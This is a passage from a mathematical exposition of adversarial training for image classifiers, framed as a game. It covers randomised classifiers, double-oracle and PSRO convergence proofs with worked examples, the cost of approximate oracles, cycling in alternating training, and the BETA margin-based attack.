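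Consider three equally likely points with different labels, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 0.55 in any direction. Any two corners can then meet halfway along their shared side, but all three cannot meet, since the centre is about 0.58 from each corner. A deterministic classifier must pick one label at each meeting place, so it can protect only one corner, and its risk is $2/3$. A randomised classifier can choose evenly between the two relevant labels at each meeting place, so it is right half the time on every corner and its risk is $1/2$. No classifier does better, since $q_u+q_v\le1$ for each of the three pairs. The attacker's optimal strategy is to send each corner to one of its two meeting places at random.

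If the budget grows to 0.58, the adversary can move all three points to the centre. The three probabilities must then add up to at most 1, so the lowest possible risk rises to $2/3$ for randomised classifiers too, and mixing no longer helps.

The norm also affects which examples are possible. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the usual one for images, the points that the attacker can reach form a box. If every two of several such boxes overlap, they all share a common point, so the triangle example cannot occur. A ring of five points, in which only neighbours' boxes overlap, is still possible. With three labels arranged so that neighbours differ, a deterministic classifier can protect only two of the five points, for a risk of $3/5$, while a randomised one can be right half of the time on each, for a risk of $1/2$. With only two labels, every constraint pairs a point of one label with a point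 of the other, and such linear programs always have an optimal solution in which every $q$ is 0 or 1. This is another way to see why two-label problems need no randomisation when the classifier is unrestricted.

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) treat the multiclass problem as set packing, the task of choosing as many non-conflicting items as possible. They identify three structural conditions on the data points that must hold for randomising to help, and construct distributions where randomising significantly lowers the optimal risk.

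All of these gaps require points with different labels that the attacker can move to the same input. Meunier and colleagues show for two labels that if the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, giving each input the label of the nearest class yields an adversarial risk of 0. The same reasoning works for more labels. On such data, a mixture of networks can still beat each of its members, but only because the developer's networks are all worse than the best possible classifier.

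## Proofs about the double-oracle algorithm

Even with a proof that a good mixture exists, a developer still has to find which networks to put in it. A linear program could find them, but the full table of risks is too large to write down. The double-oracle algorithm starts with a tiny part of this table and extends it only where one of the players could do better. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that has to cross a room while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. The robot has too many possible paths to list, but an ordinary shortest-path search quickly finds the best one against any given distribution over sensor positions.

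### The loop and its linear program

The algorithm relies on two best-response oracles. The classifier's oracle receives a mixture of attacks and returns the classifier with the lowest risk against it. The attacker's oracle receives a mixture of classifiers and returns the attack that produces the highest risk. Starting from one arbitrary classifier and one arbitrary attack, the algorithm repeats three steps:

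1. Solve the restricted game on the current table. This gives each player a meta-strategy, $p$ for the classifier and $q$ for the attacker.
2. Search the full set of attacks for the best response to $p$, and the full set of classifiers for the best response to $q$.
3. If neither response improves on the current result, stop. Otherwise add both to the table and fill in the new row and column.

Suppose that the table currently has $m$ classifiers and $n$ attacks, with risks $R_{ij}$. The classifier's meta-strategy is the solution of

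$$\min_{p,\,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{m}p_iR_{ij}\le v\ \text{ for } j=1,\dots,n,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i=1,\quad p_i\ge 0.$$

The attacker's meta-strategy solves the dual program, which maximises the risk $w$ that a mixture of attacks can guarantee:

$$\max_{q,\,w}\; w\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{n}q_jR_{ij}\ge w\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,m,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j=1,\quad q_j\ge 0.$$

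The two programs have the same optimal value, and standard software returns both solutions at once. An attack can have positive probability in $q$ only if the risk of $p$ under that attack equals $v$.

With ten networks and ten attacks, each program has eleven variables, so the oracles take nearly all the computing time. In the robot problem, too, the path search took at least 90% of the running time. On a map of 94 by 79 cells with 136 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues solved the game in 10.5 seconds and 30 iterations. A single linear program for the whole problem took 2,835 seconds, though partly because the software was running short of memory.

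### Two bounds and a proof that the loop ends

Each pass through the loop also shows how far the current mixtures are from equilibrium. Let $U$ be the risk of $p$ under the best attack against it, and let $L$ be the lowest risk that any classifier achieves against $q$. Then the value $V$ of the full game satisfies

$$L\;\le\; V\;\le\; U.$$

The upper bound holds because a classifier that plays $p$ has risk at most $U$, and $V$ is the lowest risk that any mixture can guarantee. The lower bound holds because an attacker who plays $q$ always gets at least $L$. The value of the restricted game also lies between $L$ and $U$, since each player has more options in the full game.

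The difference $U-L$ is the equilibrium gap. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone, and the pair of strategies is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. (In this section $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for the gap, not the attacker's budget.) A developer can therefore choose $\varepsilon$ in advance and stop the algorithm once the gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

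In a finite game, the gap reaches exactly zero. Suppose both best responses are already in the table. No attack in the table produces a higher risk against $p$ than the restricted value, so $U$ equals the restricted value. Likewise, $L$ equals the restricted value, so the gap is zero. Therefore, whenever the gap is positive, at least one response is new. A game with $M$ classifiers and $N$ attacks has only $M+N-2$ strategies left to add after the initial pair, so the algorithm finds an exact equilibrium after at most $M+N-1$ iterations.

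In the worst case, the table grows until it contains the whole game, and solving a single linear program would have been faster. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability $1/3$, so the algorithm has to find all three moves. The hope is that most large games have an equilibrium with few strategies, and that the oracles find those strategies quickly.

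### The three-point example, step by step

The example from the first section shows the algorithm at work if we add a third classifier, which always answers +1, and a third attack, which leaves every point alone. The other two attacks move both outer points to 0 and the middle point to the left or right. The full table of risks is:

| | None | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
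| $f_2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

We start with $f_1$ and "none". If several strategies are equally good responses, the oracle returns the one that comes first in the table.

| Step | Classifier's meta-strategy | Attacker's meta-strategy | Restricted value | $L$ | $U$ | Gap | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $f_1$ | None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 | Left |
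| 2 | $f_1$ | Left | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | $f_2$ |
| 3 | $f_2$ | Left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | Right |
| 4 | $f_1$ or $f_2$, evenly | Left or right, evenly | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Always +1 |
| 5 | Always +1 | Left or right, evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | – |

In step 1, $f_1$ has a risk of only $1/4$ because the restricted game contains no real attack. The attacker's oracle finds "left", which fools $f_1$ on every point. The classifier responds with $f_2$, and the attacker responds to that with "right". In step 4, the restricted game contains the even mixture from the first section, which has a risk of $3/4$. The attacker can't improve on this, but the classifier can by always answering +1, which has a risk of $1/2$ against the attacker's mixture. Once that classifier is in the table, neither player can improve, and the value of the game is $1/2$.

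The restricted value goes from $1/4$ to $1$, then to $1/2$, $3/4$ and $1/2$, so on its own it is a poor measure of progress. The gap is a better measure, although it doesn't shrink between steps 2 and 3.

How the oracle breaks ties can change the steps the algorithm takes. In step 2, always answering +1 is as good a response to "left" as $f_2$. If the oracle had returned that response instead, the upper bound would have fallen to $1/2$ in the next step, and the algorithm would have skipped the mixture.

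The result also depends on which strategies an oracle can return. If the classifier's oracle could search only $f_1$ and $f_2$, the algorithm would stop at step 4 with a gap of zero and a value of $3/4$. Both would be correct for the smaller game, but the developer would not learn that a simpler and more robust classifier exists.

### Continuous games

Counting the strategies left to add no longer works as a proof when there are infinitely many. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) instead proves that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, the algorithm reaches an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in finitely many steps if each player's strategy set is compact and the payoff is continuous in both players' choices. For vectors of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded.

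Suppose that the double-oracle algorithm never stops, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the meta-strategies at step $t$. By compactness, they converge to some $p^*$ and $q^*$ along a subsequence. Once the algorithm adds an attack, that attack stays in the restricted game, so its risk against $p_t$ is at most the restricted value $R(p_t,q_t)$ at every later step. In the limit, its risk against $p^*$ is at most $R(p^*,q^*)$. By continuity, the same bound holds for every limit of added attacks.

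The best responses to the $p_t$ are themselves added attacks. By compactness again, we can choose the steps so that these responses converge to some attack $\hat a$, and then

$$U_t\;\to\; R(p^*,\hat a)\;\le\; R(p^*,q^*).$$

But $U_t$ is never below the restricted value, which converges to $R(p^*,q^*)$. So $U_t$ also converges to $R(p^*,q^*)$, and $L_t$ does as well by the same argument for the classifiers. The gap therefore tends to zero along these steps and eventually drops to $\varepsilon$ or below.

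The gap $U - L$ can rise from one step to the next, as Adam and colleagues point out. But if a developer keeps the classifier mixture with the lowest $U$ so far and the attacker mixture with the highest $L$, the gap for that pair never increases, even if the two mixtures come from different steps.

The theorem does not bound the number of steps. We can derive a crude bound if the risk changes by at most $K$ times the distance that a strategy moves. While the gap is larger than $\varepsilon$, at least one player has a response that beats the restricted value by more than $\varepsilon/2$. None of that player's stored strategies does this, so the new response must be more than $\varepsilon/(2K)$ away from all of them. Only finitely many points that far apart fit into a bounded set, but in $d$ dimensions their number can be of the order of $(K/\varepsilon)^d$, and $d$ can be in the millions for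 a network.

Adam and colleagues tested the double-oracle algorithm on games small enough to find best responses by searching a grid or solving an integer program. One was a polynomial game on $[-1,1]$. At equilibrium, one player always plays 0.2, while the other plays 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. The algorithm converged much faster on this game than fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the plain average of the opponent's past strategies.

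The error count doesn't satisfy the continuity condition. When an input lies just on the correct side of a decision boundary, a tiny change to the input or the weights can switch the loss from 0 to 1. Without continuity, a best response may not exist. In the threshold example from the previous section, raising the threshold towards 1 always helps, but the benefit is lost at 1 itself. An exact oracle therefore has nothing to return, and an approximate one might return 0.999.

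Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem if the network's output is continuous in its inputs and weights, as it is for common architectures. If the developer also restricts the weights to a closed, bounded range, the theorem applies, and the result is an equilibrium for cross-entropy, though not necessarily for the error count.

A developer who wants to keep the error count can instead rely on the game being finite on a computer. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) does this for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. The original proof then applies without requiring continuity, but the only limit on the number of steps is the number of possible strategies, which is astronomically large.

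### The cost of approximate oracles

All of these proofs assume exact best responses. Kroupa and Votroubek (2021) extend the continuous case to general-sum games with more than two players in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, and they state explicitly that each player must solve its optimisation problem to global optimality. For neural networks, one oracle is a training run and the other is an attack such as PGD, and neither finds a global optimum.

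Suppose that the attack found by the oracle produces a risk of $\hat U$ against $p$, at most $\delta_1$ below the true maximum $U$. Suppose also that the newly trained classifier has a risk of $\hat L$ against $q$, at most $\delta_2$ above the true minimum $L$. Then $U\le\hat U+\delta_1$ and $L\ge\hat L-\delta_2$, so

$$U-L\;\le\;(\hat U-\hat L)+\delta_1+\delta_2.$$

So the true gap is at most the measured gap plus the two errors. If the measured gap is 0.02 and the errors are at most 0.10 and 0.03, the true gap could be as large as 0.15.

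These errors can also only lower the measured gap, because no attack does better than the best attack and no trained classifier does better than the best classifier. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, that approximate responses give only a lower bound on what a player could gain by deviating. A weak oracle therefore makes the result look better. In the three-point example, an attack oracle that never moves a point would end the algorithm at step 1 with a risk of $1/4$ and a measured gap of 0, although the true gap there is $3/4$.

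The inequality needs an upper bound on $\delta_1$, but PGD doesn't provide one. Longer attacks can only give a lower bound. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, going from seven to twenty steps of PGD lowered the network's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, so seven-step PGD would have had an error of at least 0.042 as an oracle against that network. Exact attacks aren't realistic because the problem is NP-hard. A small measured gap therefore doesn't prove by itself that the true gap is small.

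The finished mixture's adversarial risk is at most $\hat U+\delta_1$ whatever happened during training, so a developer who only wants to know how robust the mixture is needs $\delta_1$ but not the training error $\delta_2$. The training error matters for determining whether a better mixture exists.

Oliehoek and colleagues defined a weaker equilibrium for players with limited computing power. In a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, neither player finds an improvement when it runs its own oracle once. If both oracles come within $\varepsilon$ of the best response, this is also an ordinary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. They proved that their version of the double-oracle algorithm always ends in a resource-bounded equilibrium if the oracles are deterministic. In their experiments, the oracles started from random weights, so a search that failed once might succeed on another run. They therefore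 ran the algorithm for a fixed number of iterations and discarded any response that didn't improve on the current mixture.

To test the finished mixtures, they trained new networks of various sizes to exploit them. On artificial data with nine clusters, these networks could gain almost nothing against the double-oracle mixture, while even small ones could exploit an ordinary GAN. This measure has the same weakness as the measured gap, and it can fall below zero when the new opponents are worse than the ones already in the mixture. A developer can keep the gap from going negative by also checking the stored strategies and using the best response among old and new.

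### Why the old strategies have to stay

The convergence proof depends on a table that only grows. Deleting networks with a probability of zero saves memory, but the algorithm can then find the same networks again and again.

This happens in the three-point example. At step 3 the players use only $f_2$ and "left", so suppose the developer deletes $f_1$ and "none". The attacker responds to $f_2$ with "right", after which "left" has probability zero, so the developer deletes it. The classifier responds to "right" with $f_1$, which replaces $f_2$. The attacker responds to $f_1$ with "left", which replaces "right". The classifier then responds to "left" with $f_2$, which returns the players to $f_2$ and "left". The lower bound is $1/2$ and the upper bound is 1 throughout this cycle, so the gap never shrinks.

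Each strategy deleted in this loop was also dominated in the restricted game, meaning that another strategy was at least as good against every opponent strategy found so far. Deleting only dominated strategies therefore doesn't prevent such loops, because a strategy that is dominated in the restricted game may be necessary in the full one.

Retraining a stored network effectively deletes the old version, so an attack that the old version could withstand may work again. The network's row in the table is also out of date until the developer remeasures its risks, and a linear program that uses the old numbers can give the network the wrong probability. The developer can start a new network from a copy of an old one's weights, as long as the original stays in the table unchanged.

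The bounds $L$ and $U$ remain valid after a deletion, since they apply to any two mixtures, however the developer found them. Deletion removes only the guarantee that the gap will eventually close. Oliehoek and colleagues criticize an earlier method, Fictitious GAN, for losing its convergence guarantee because its developers kept only the last five networks to save resources.

### How long the algorithm can take

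For two decades, researchers knew little about how many iterations the double-oracle algorithm needs, except that the number is finite. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) constructed games in which the number is extremely large, even though a simple equilibrium exists and both oracles are exact.

Their main example is a game in which both players name a number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name $n-1$. Suppose the largest number in the table is 7. In the restricted game both players name 7, and the best response is 8, because it wins 2 points while anything larger wins only 1. Once 8 is added, the best response is 9, and the algorithm keeps climbing one number at a time. The gap doesn't shrink during the climb,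 since each player could always gain 2 points by going one higher.

If the players choose the $k$ binary digits of their numbers one at a time, the rules need only about $k$ states, but there are $2^k$ possible numbers. With 20 digits and a random start, the algorithm typically needs hundreds of thousands of iterations.

Zhang and Sandholm proved five such results. All concern games in which players move from state to state, but they differ in what the players can see and in which choices the proof assumes are as unfavourable as possible. In a tree-shaped game, each state can be reached in only one way.

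| Class of game | Strategies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Choices behind the lower bound | Accuracy that takes exponentially many iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, visible state | Exponentially many | Any | Exact or nearly exact equilibrium |
| Zero-sum, hidden state | 1 | Random start | Constant error |
| Zero-sum, visible state | 1 | Random start, worst-case ties between best responses | Constant error |
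| Not zero-sum, tree-shaped, hidden state | 1 | Worst-case start and restricted equilibria | Error of order $1/k$ |
| Zero-sum, tree-shaped, visible state | 2 | Worst-case start, restricted equilibria and best responses | Error of order $1/k$ |

The first result uses a game in which one player guesses the other's string of $k$ digits. This result is the mildest of the five, because the algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations. Zhang and Sandholm also considered a rule that adds a response only if it improves the payoff by some minimum amount. Under this rule, the proof of the last result fails, but the other four proofs still work.

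None of these games is a contest between a classifier and an attacker, so the results leave open whether adversarial training needs exponentially many iterations. It is conceivable, because a network's weights are also a short description of an enormous number of strategies. But it would require a long series of networks and attacks in which each best response makes only the smallest useful step, and nobody has shown that image data produce such a series. Zhang and Sandholm write that in practice, tens or hundreds of iterations have been enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate.

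Having the oracles respond to something other than the restricted equilibrium doesn't remove the problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved that for every rule that computes the meta-strategy from the restricted table alone, and for any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies per player in which the algorithm either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all $N$ strategies first. Such a rule ignores the payoffs outside the table, so one can choose them to make each new response nearly useless.

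They also proved that a different rule can solve the same kind of game in at most $S+2$ iterations, where $S$ is the number of strategies in an equilibrium. That rule needs payoffs from the full game, which a developer doesn't have. Their practical substitute trains several candidate responses, estimates how exploitable the set would be with each one added, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. For classifiers, this would mean several training runs for every network added to the table.

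### Methods with a known rate

If the list of classifiers is fixed, there are methods with a guaranteed rate of convergence. Meunier and colleagues give a descent method for a list of $L$ networks (here $L$ is no longer the lower bound). Their algorithm starts with equal probabilities $\lambda$ and repeats three operations. It attacks the current mixture, measures the loss $g_k$ of each network $k$ on the attacked data, and updates

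$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\big(\lambda-\eta\, g\big),\qquad \eta=\frac{2}{M\sqrt{LT}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\Pi$ returns the closest point at which the probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1. The vector $g$ is a subgradient, which generalizes the gradient to functions with kinks. Probability shifts from networks with high losses to the others.

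Suppose that the attack is accurate enough for each network's loss to be within $\delta$ of its loss under a true best response. Then the best mixture found during the run has a risk on the sample that exceeds the lowest possible by at most

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

For the error count, $M=1$, so with four networks and 10,000 rounds the bound is $2\delta+0.04$. Reducing the last term to 0.01 would take 160,000 rounds, each with a new attack on the whole sample. More rounds do not reduce $2\delta$, so a developer with an attack of unknown quality is no better off than with the double-oracle algorithm. The bound also compares the result only with other mixtures of the same four networks, so the result can still be poor if all four networks are poor.

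The multiplicative-weights method replaces the projection with a simpler update. After each round, it multiplies each network's probability by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the network's loss in that round, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Its guarantee bounds the regret, which is the total loss over all rounds minus that of the best single strategy in hindsight. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) quotes the standard bound, which is that with $L$ strategies and losses between −1 and 1, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln L}$.

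Low regret also means a small gap. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the classifier's mixtures over all rounds, and let $\bar q$ be the even mixture of the attacks $a_1,\dots,a_T$. If every attack comes within $\delta$ of the highest possible risk against the mixture it faces, then

$$\max_a R(\bar p,a)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(p_t,a_t)+\delta,\qquad \min_i R(i,\bar q)\;=\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(p_t,a_t)-\frac{\text{regret}}{T}.$$

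Subtracting the two gives a gap of at most $\delta+\text{regret}/T$ in the game on the fixed list of networks. With four networks and 10,000 rounds, this is $\delta+0.017$. Multiplicative weights has a larger advantage over the subgradient method when the list is longer, because its bound depends on the length $L$ only through a logarithm. For 1,000 networks and the same number of rounds, the terms that depend on $T$ are 0.04 for multiplicative weights and 0.63 for the subgradient method.

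Online Double Oracle runs the multiplicative-weights update on a table of the strategies found so far and regularly calls the oracles for new strategies to add. According to Wang and colleagues, the gap shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is the larger of the two players' final numbers of strategies. The algorithm resets all probabilities to equal values whenever it adds a new strategy, which discards what it has learned.

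Wang and colleagues avoid the reset by giving each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the table from the start. They can compute this weight without replaying the earlier rounds, because a strategy's total past loss equals the number of rounds times its loss against the opponent's average mixture. If two stored strategies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one would have earned a weight of 3, the probabilities become $1/3$, $1/6$ and $1/2$, while a reset would make them all $1/3$. Avoiding the reset improves the rate to $\sqrt{k/T}$ if the total penalty for adding strategies grows at most in proportion to $k$. Their measurements support this condition, but they haven't proved it in general. The improved rate also applies only to the gap measured against strategies that the algorithm has already found, and the theorems assume that payoffs are exact and that strategies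 are never removed from the table.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues generalized the double-oracle algorithm into a framework called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The loop is the same, but they train neural networks to get the best responses and estimate the payoffs in the table from simulations. They developed PSRO for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and tested it on poker and on games in small grid worlds.

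PSRO also leaves open how to compute the meta-strategies. If they are an equilibrium of the restricted game, PSRO is the double-oracle algorithm. If they give every stored strategy equal probability, it is fictitious play, and if they put all the probability on each player's latest strategy, it is iterated best response. Lanctot and colleagues worried that responses to an exact equilibrium might be useless against strategies outside it. One of their rules therefore gives every stored strategy at least a small probability, so that each new network trains against all of them.

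A developer who applies the double-oracle loop to neural classifiers is using PSRO in this sense. The developer responds to a mixture of attacks by training a network on images altered by attacks drawn from $q$. The attacker responds to a mixture of networks by using the gradient of their average loss, weighted by $p$. The attacker can compute this gradient one network at a time and add up the results, which keeps memory use low, but each attack step takes one gradient computation per network in the mixture.

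Bighashdel and colleagues state that PSRO with restricted equilibria inherits the convergence guarantee for finite games if the oracle has a nonzero probability of finding an improvement whenever a player could improve. This condition is easier to meet than finding an exact best response, but it only guarantees eventual convergence, not convergence within any useful time. For example, an attack that tries one random perturbation per image meets the condition. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and under the usual budget each can change by any whole number from −8 to 8. If only one combination fools the network, a random guess finds it with a probability of about $10^{-3780}$.

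Estimated payoffs add a smaller error, which we can control. If every entry in the table is within $\eta$ of the true risk, the restricted value is off by at most $\eta$, and the computed mixture is within $2\eta$ of the best one for the restricted game. An error rate measured on 10,000 independent test images has a standard error of at most 0.005, and more images would reduce it further. More images would not correct the error from an attack that misses the worst perturbations, because the same attack would miss them on the new images too.

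## Counterexamples that show where the guarantees end

The guarantees so far assume that old strategies remain available and that both players score the game by counting errors. They also assume that the attacker gets one attempt, without seeing which network the classifier draws, and that the data and perturbations in deployment match those in the game. When one of these assumptions fails, the guarantee can fail too, often in an example small enough to work out by hand.

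### Alternating best responses can cycle

In iterated best response, a developer retrains a network against the latest attack, attacks the new network and then retrains again. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this process may never converge, even in a game that has a robust pure equilibrium.

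Their classifier is linear and predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. For an input with label $y$ (+1 or −1), feature $i$ has the mean $y\mu_i$, and the features are independent of each other. The attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label. The payoff is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta))\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

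The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise grows linearly. The second term penalises large weights.

The attacker's best response moves feature $i$ by $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, whatever the input. Suppose a weak feature has $\mu=0.01$ and the budget is $\varepsilon=0.02$. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts its mean for label +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. The feature is now negatively correlated with the label, so a classifier retrained on the altered data gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original mean up to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. If there are enough such features and $\lambda$ is large enough, their weights also don't shrink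 to zero, so training doesn't converge.

At equilibrium, by contrast, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so that the feature carries no information on average, and the classifier gives it zero weight. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone, and every equilibrium of the game has this classifier. The equilibrium depends on the attacker continuing to move features that the classifier ignores. Pinot and colleagues called this sort of equilibrium pathological, and even a small penalty on moving features would remove it.

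Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one robust feature, which matches the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features with the numbers above. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, so their sum in the direction of the label averages about 20, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. A classifier that uses them is almost perfect on unaltered data, but an attacker can make it always wrong by turning 20 into −20. Alternating training produced such a classifier, with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% robust accuracy. When they instead minimised the worst-case loss directly, by inserting the formula for the attacker's best response into the objective, the classifier scored 70% on both measures.

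On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with a budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps per round, the direct method reached a robust accuracy of about 80% after ten rounds, and alternating training reached about 20%. With one step per round, the gap almost disappeared. This is expected because, where the loss is positive, its gradient with respect to $w$ at the first step is $-yx+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ in both methods. They differ only from the second step on, when alternating training still uses an attack designed for the old weights. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new attack before each step, so the cycling result has little bearing on it. The result matters more for the double-oracle algorithm, which trains every new network to completion.

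Training the classifier on all past attacks in equal shares breaks the cycle. The first attack gives the weak features a mean of −0.01 and the second a mean of 0.03, so the average is 0.01. The classifier returns to positive weights, and the attacker shifts the mean to −0.01 again. After one more round like this, the four attacks average 0, and the classifier's best response ignores the weak features. The double-oracle algorithm calculates the shares instead of fixing them in advance. Here they are $3/4$ for the attack that lowers the mean and $1/4$ for the one that raises it. On a finite training set, the payoff is continuous and the weights can be kept within a fixed range, so the theorem of Adam and colleagues applies and the gap eventually falls below any chosen tolerance.

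The developer then has to deploy the average of the classifiers rather than the latest one. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work on low-regret methods in which average play approaches an equilibrium while the players' moves keep cycling. For a linear classifier, averaging the weights is enough because the hinge loss is convex in $w$. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the developer has to keep the individual networks.

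Another way to avoid cycles is to soften the responses. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that alternating updates converge to an equilibrium if the attacker is penalised for moving too far from a reference distribution. The proof covers an idealised driving game, and the equilibrium is that of the penalised game.

### A higher loss need not be an error

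The attacker wants errors, but PGD usually maximises cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the two goals can conflict. Suppose that an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an image in a three-class problem:

| | Probability of true class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
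|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | Correct |
| Perturbation B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | Wrong |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so an attacker who maximises it picks A and fails. With $K$ classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of almost $\ln K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes, while a wrong one can have a loss just above $\ln 2\approx0.69$. With two classes, a correct prediction cannot have a higher loss than a wrong one, because the prediction is wrong exactly when the true class has a probability below one half.

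The conflict can also arise for a real classifier and perturbation set. Robey and colleagues give a linear example in which an input $(x_1,x_2)$ gets the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$ for the three classes. The input $(0,-1)$ belongs to the first class, and the attacker can move it by a distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where it is 0.97. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. Moving the input diagonally to about $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives a cross-entropy of only 0.92, but the classifier is wrong there because the third class scores 0.57 and the first scores 0.43. PGD would miss this error even if it found the exact maximum of the cross-entropy.

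Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives. For each wrong class $j$, they define the negative margin

$$M_j(x)=f_j(x)-f_y(x),$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ and $y$ is the true class. A positive value means an error. Training then becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \eta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}M_j(x+\eta).$$

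The attacker maximises the largest negative margin, so an exact solution finds an error whenever one exists. The classifier still minimises cross-entropy, $\ell$, because a low cross-entropy implies few errors. The two players now optimise different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class, projects every step back into the perturbation set and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Their training method, BETA-AT, updates the network on these perturbations. They compared it with standard PGD training and two variants, TRADES and MART, using a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. The table shows the lowest robust accuracy under four attacks: ten-step and forty-step PGD, ten-step BETA, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. "Best" is the version of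 the network that did best on validation images during training, and "final" is the last one.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack, best | Lowest robust accuracy, best | Lowest robust accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
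| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

If the developer stops training at the right moment, BETA-AT is hardly more robust than the other methods. With ten steps, it beats PGD by 0.7 percentage points, but each training pass takes much more compute because BETA-AT runs a search for every class. Its main advantage is that the final network is almost as good as the best one reached during training.

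When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on nine leading robust networks and ran about five times as fast. But APGD-T, an existing targeted attack, found at least as many errors as BETA on all nine. So evaluators already had a good remedy for the problem, even if many developers still trained with cross-entropy attacks.

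Robey and colleagues write that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which goes too far. Whenever a network makes an error, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$. This holds for every perturbation, including the worst one, and therefore

$$\text{adversarial risk}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\ln 2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),y\big)\Big].$$

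An average worst-case loss of 0.07 would guarantee a risk of at most about 10%. The bound becomes useless once the average loss exceeds 0.69, so only networks that are already very robust benefit from it. Like every such bound, it requires the true maximum loss, not PGD's estimate.

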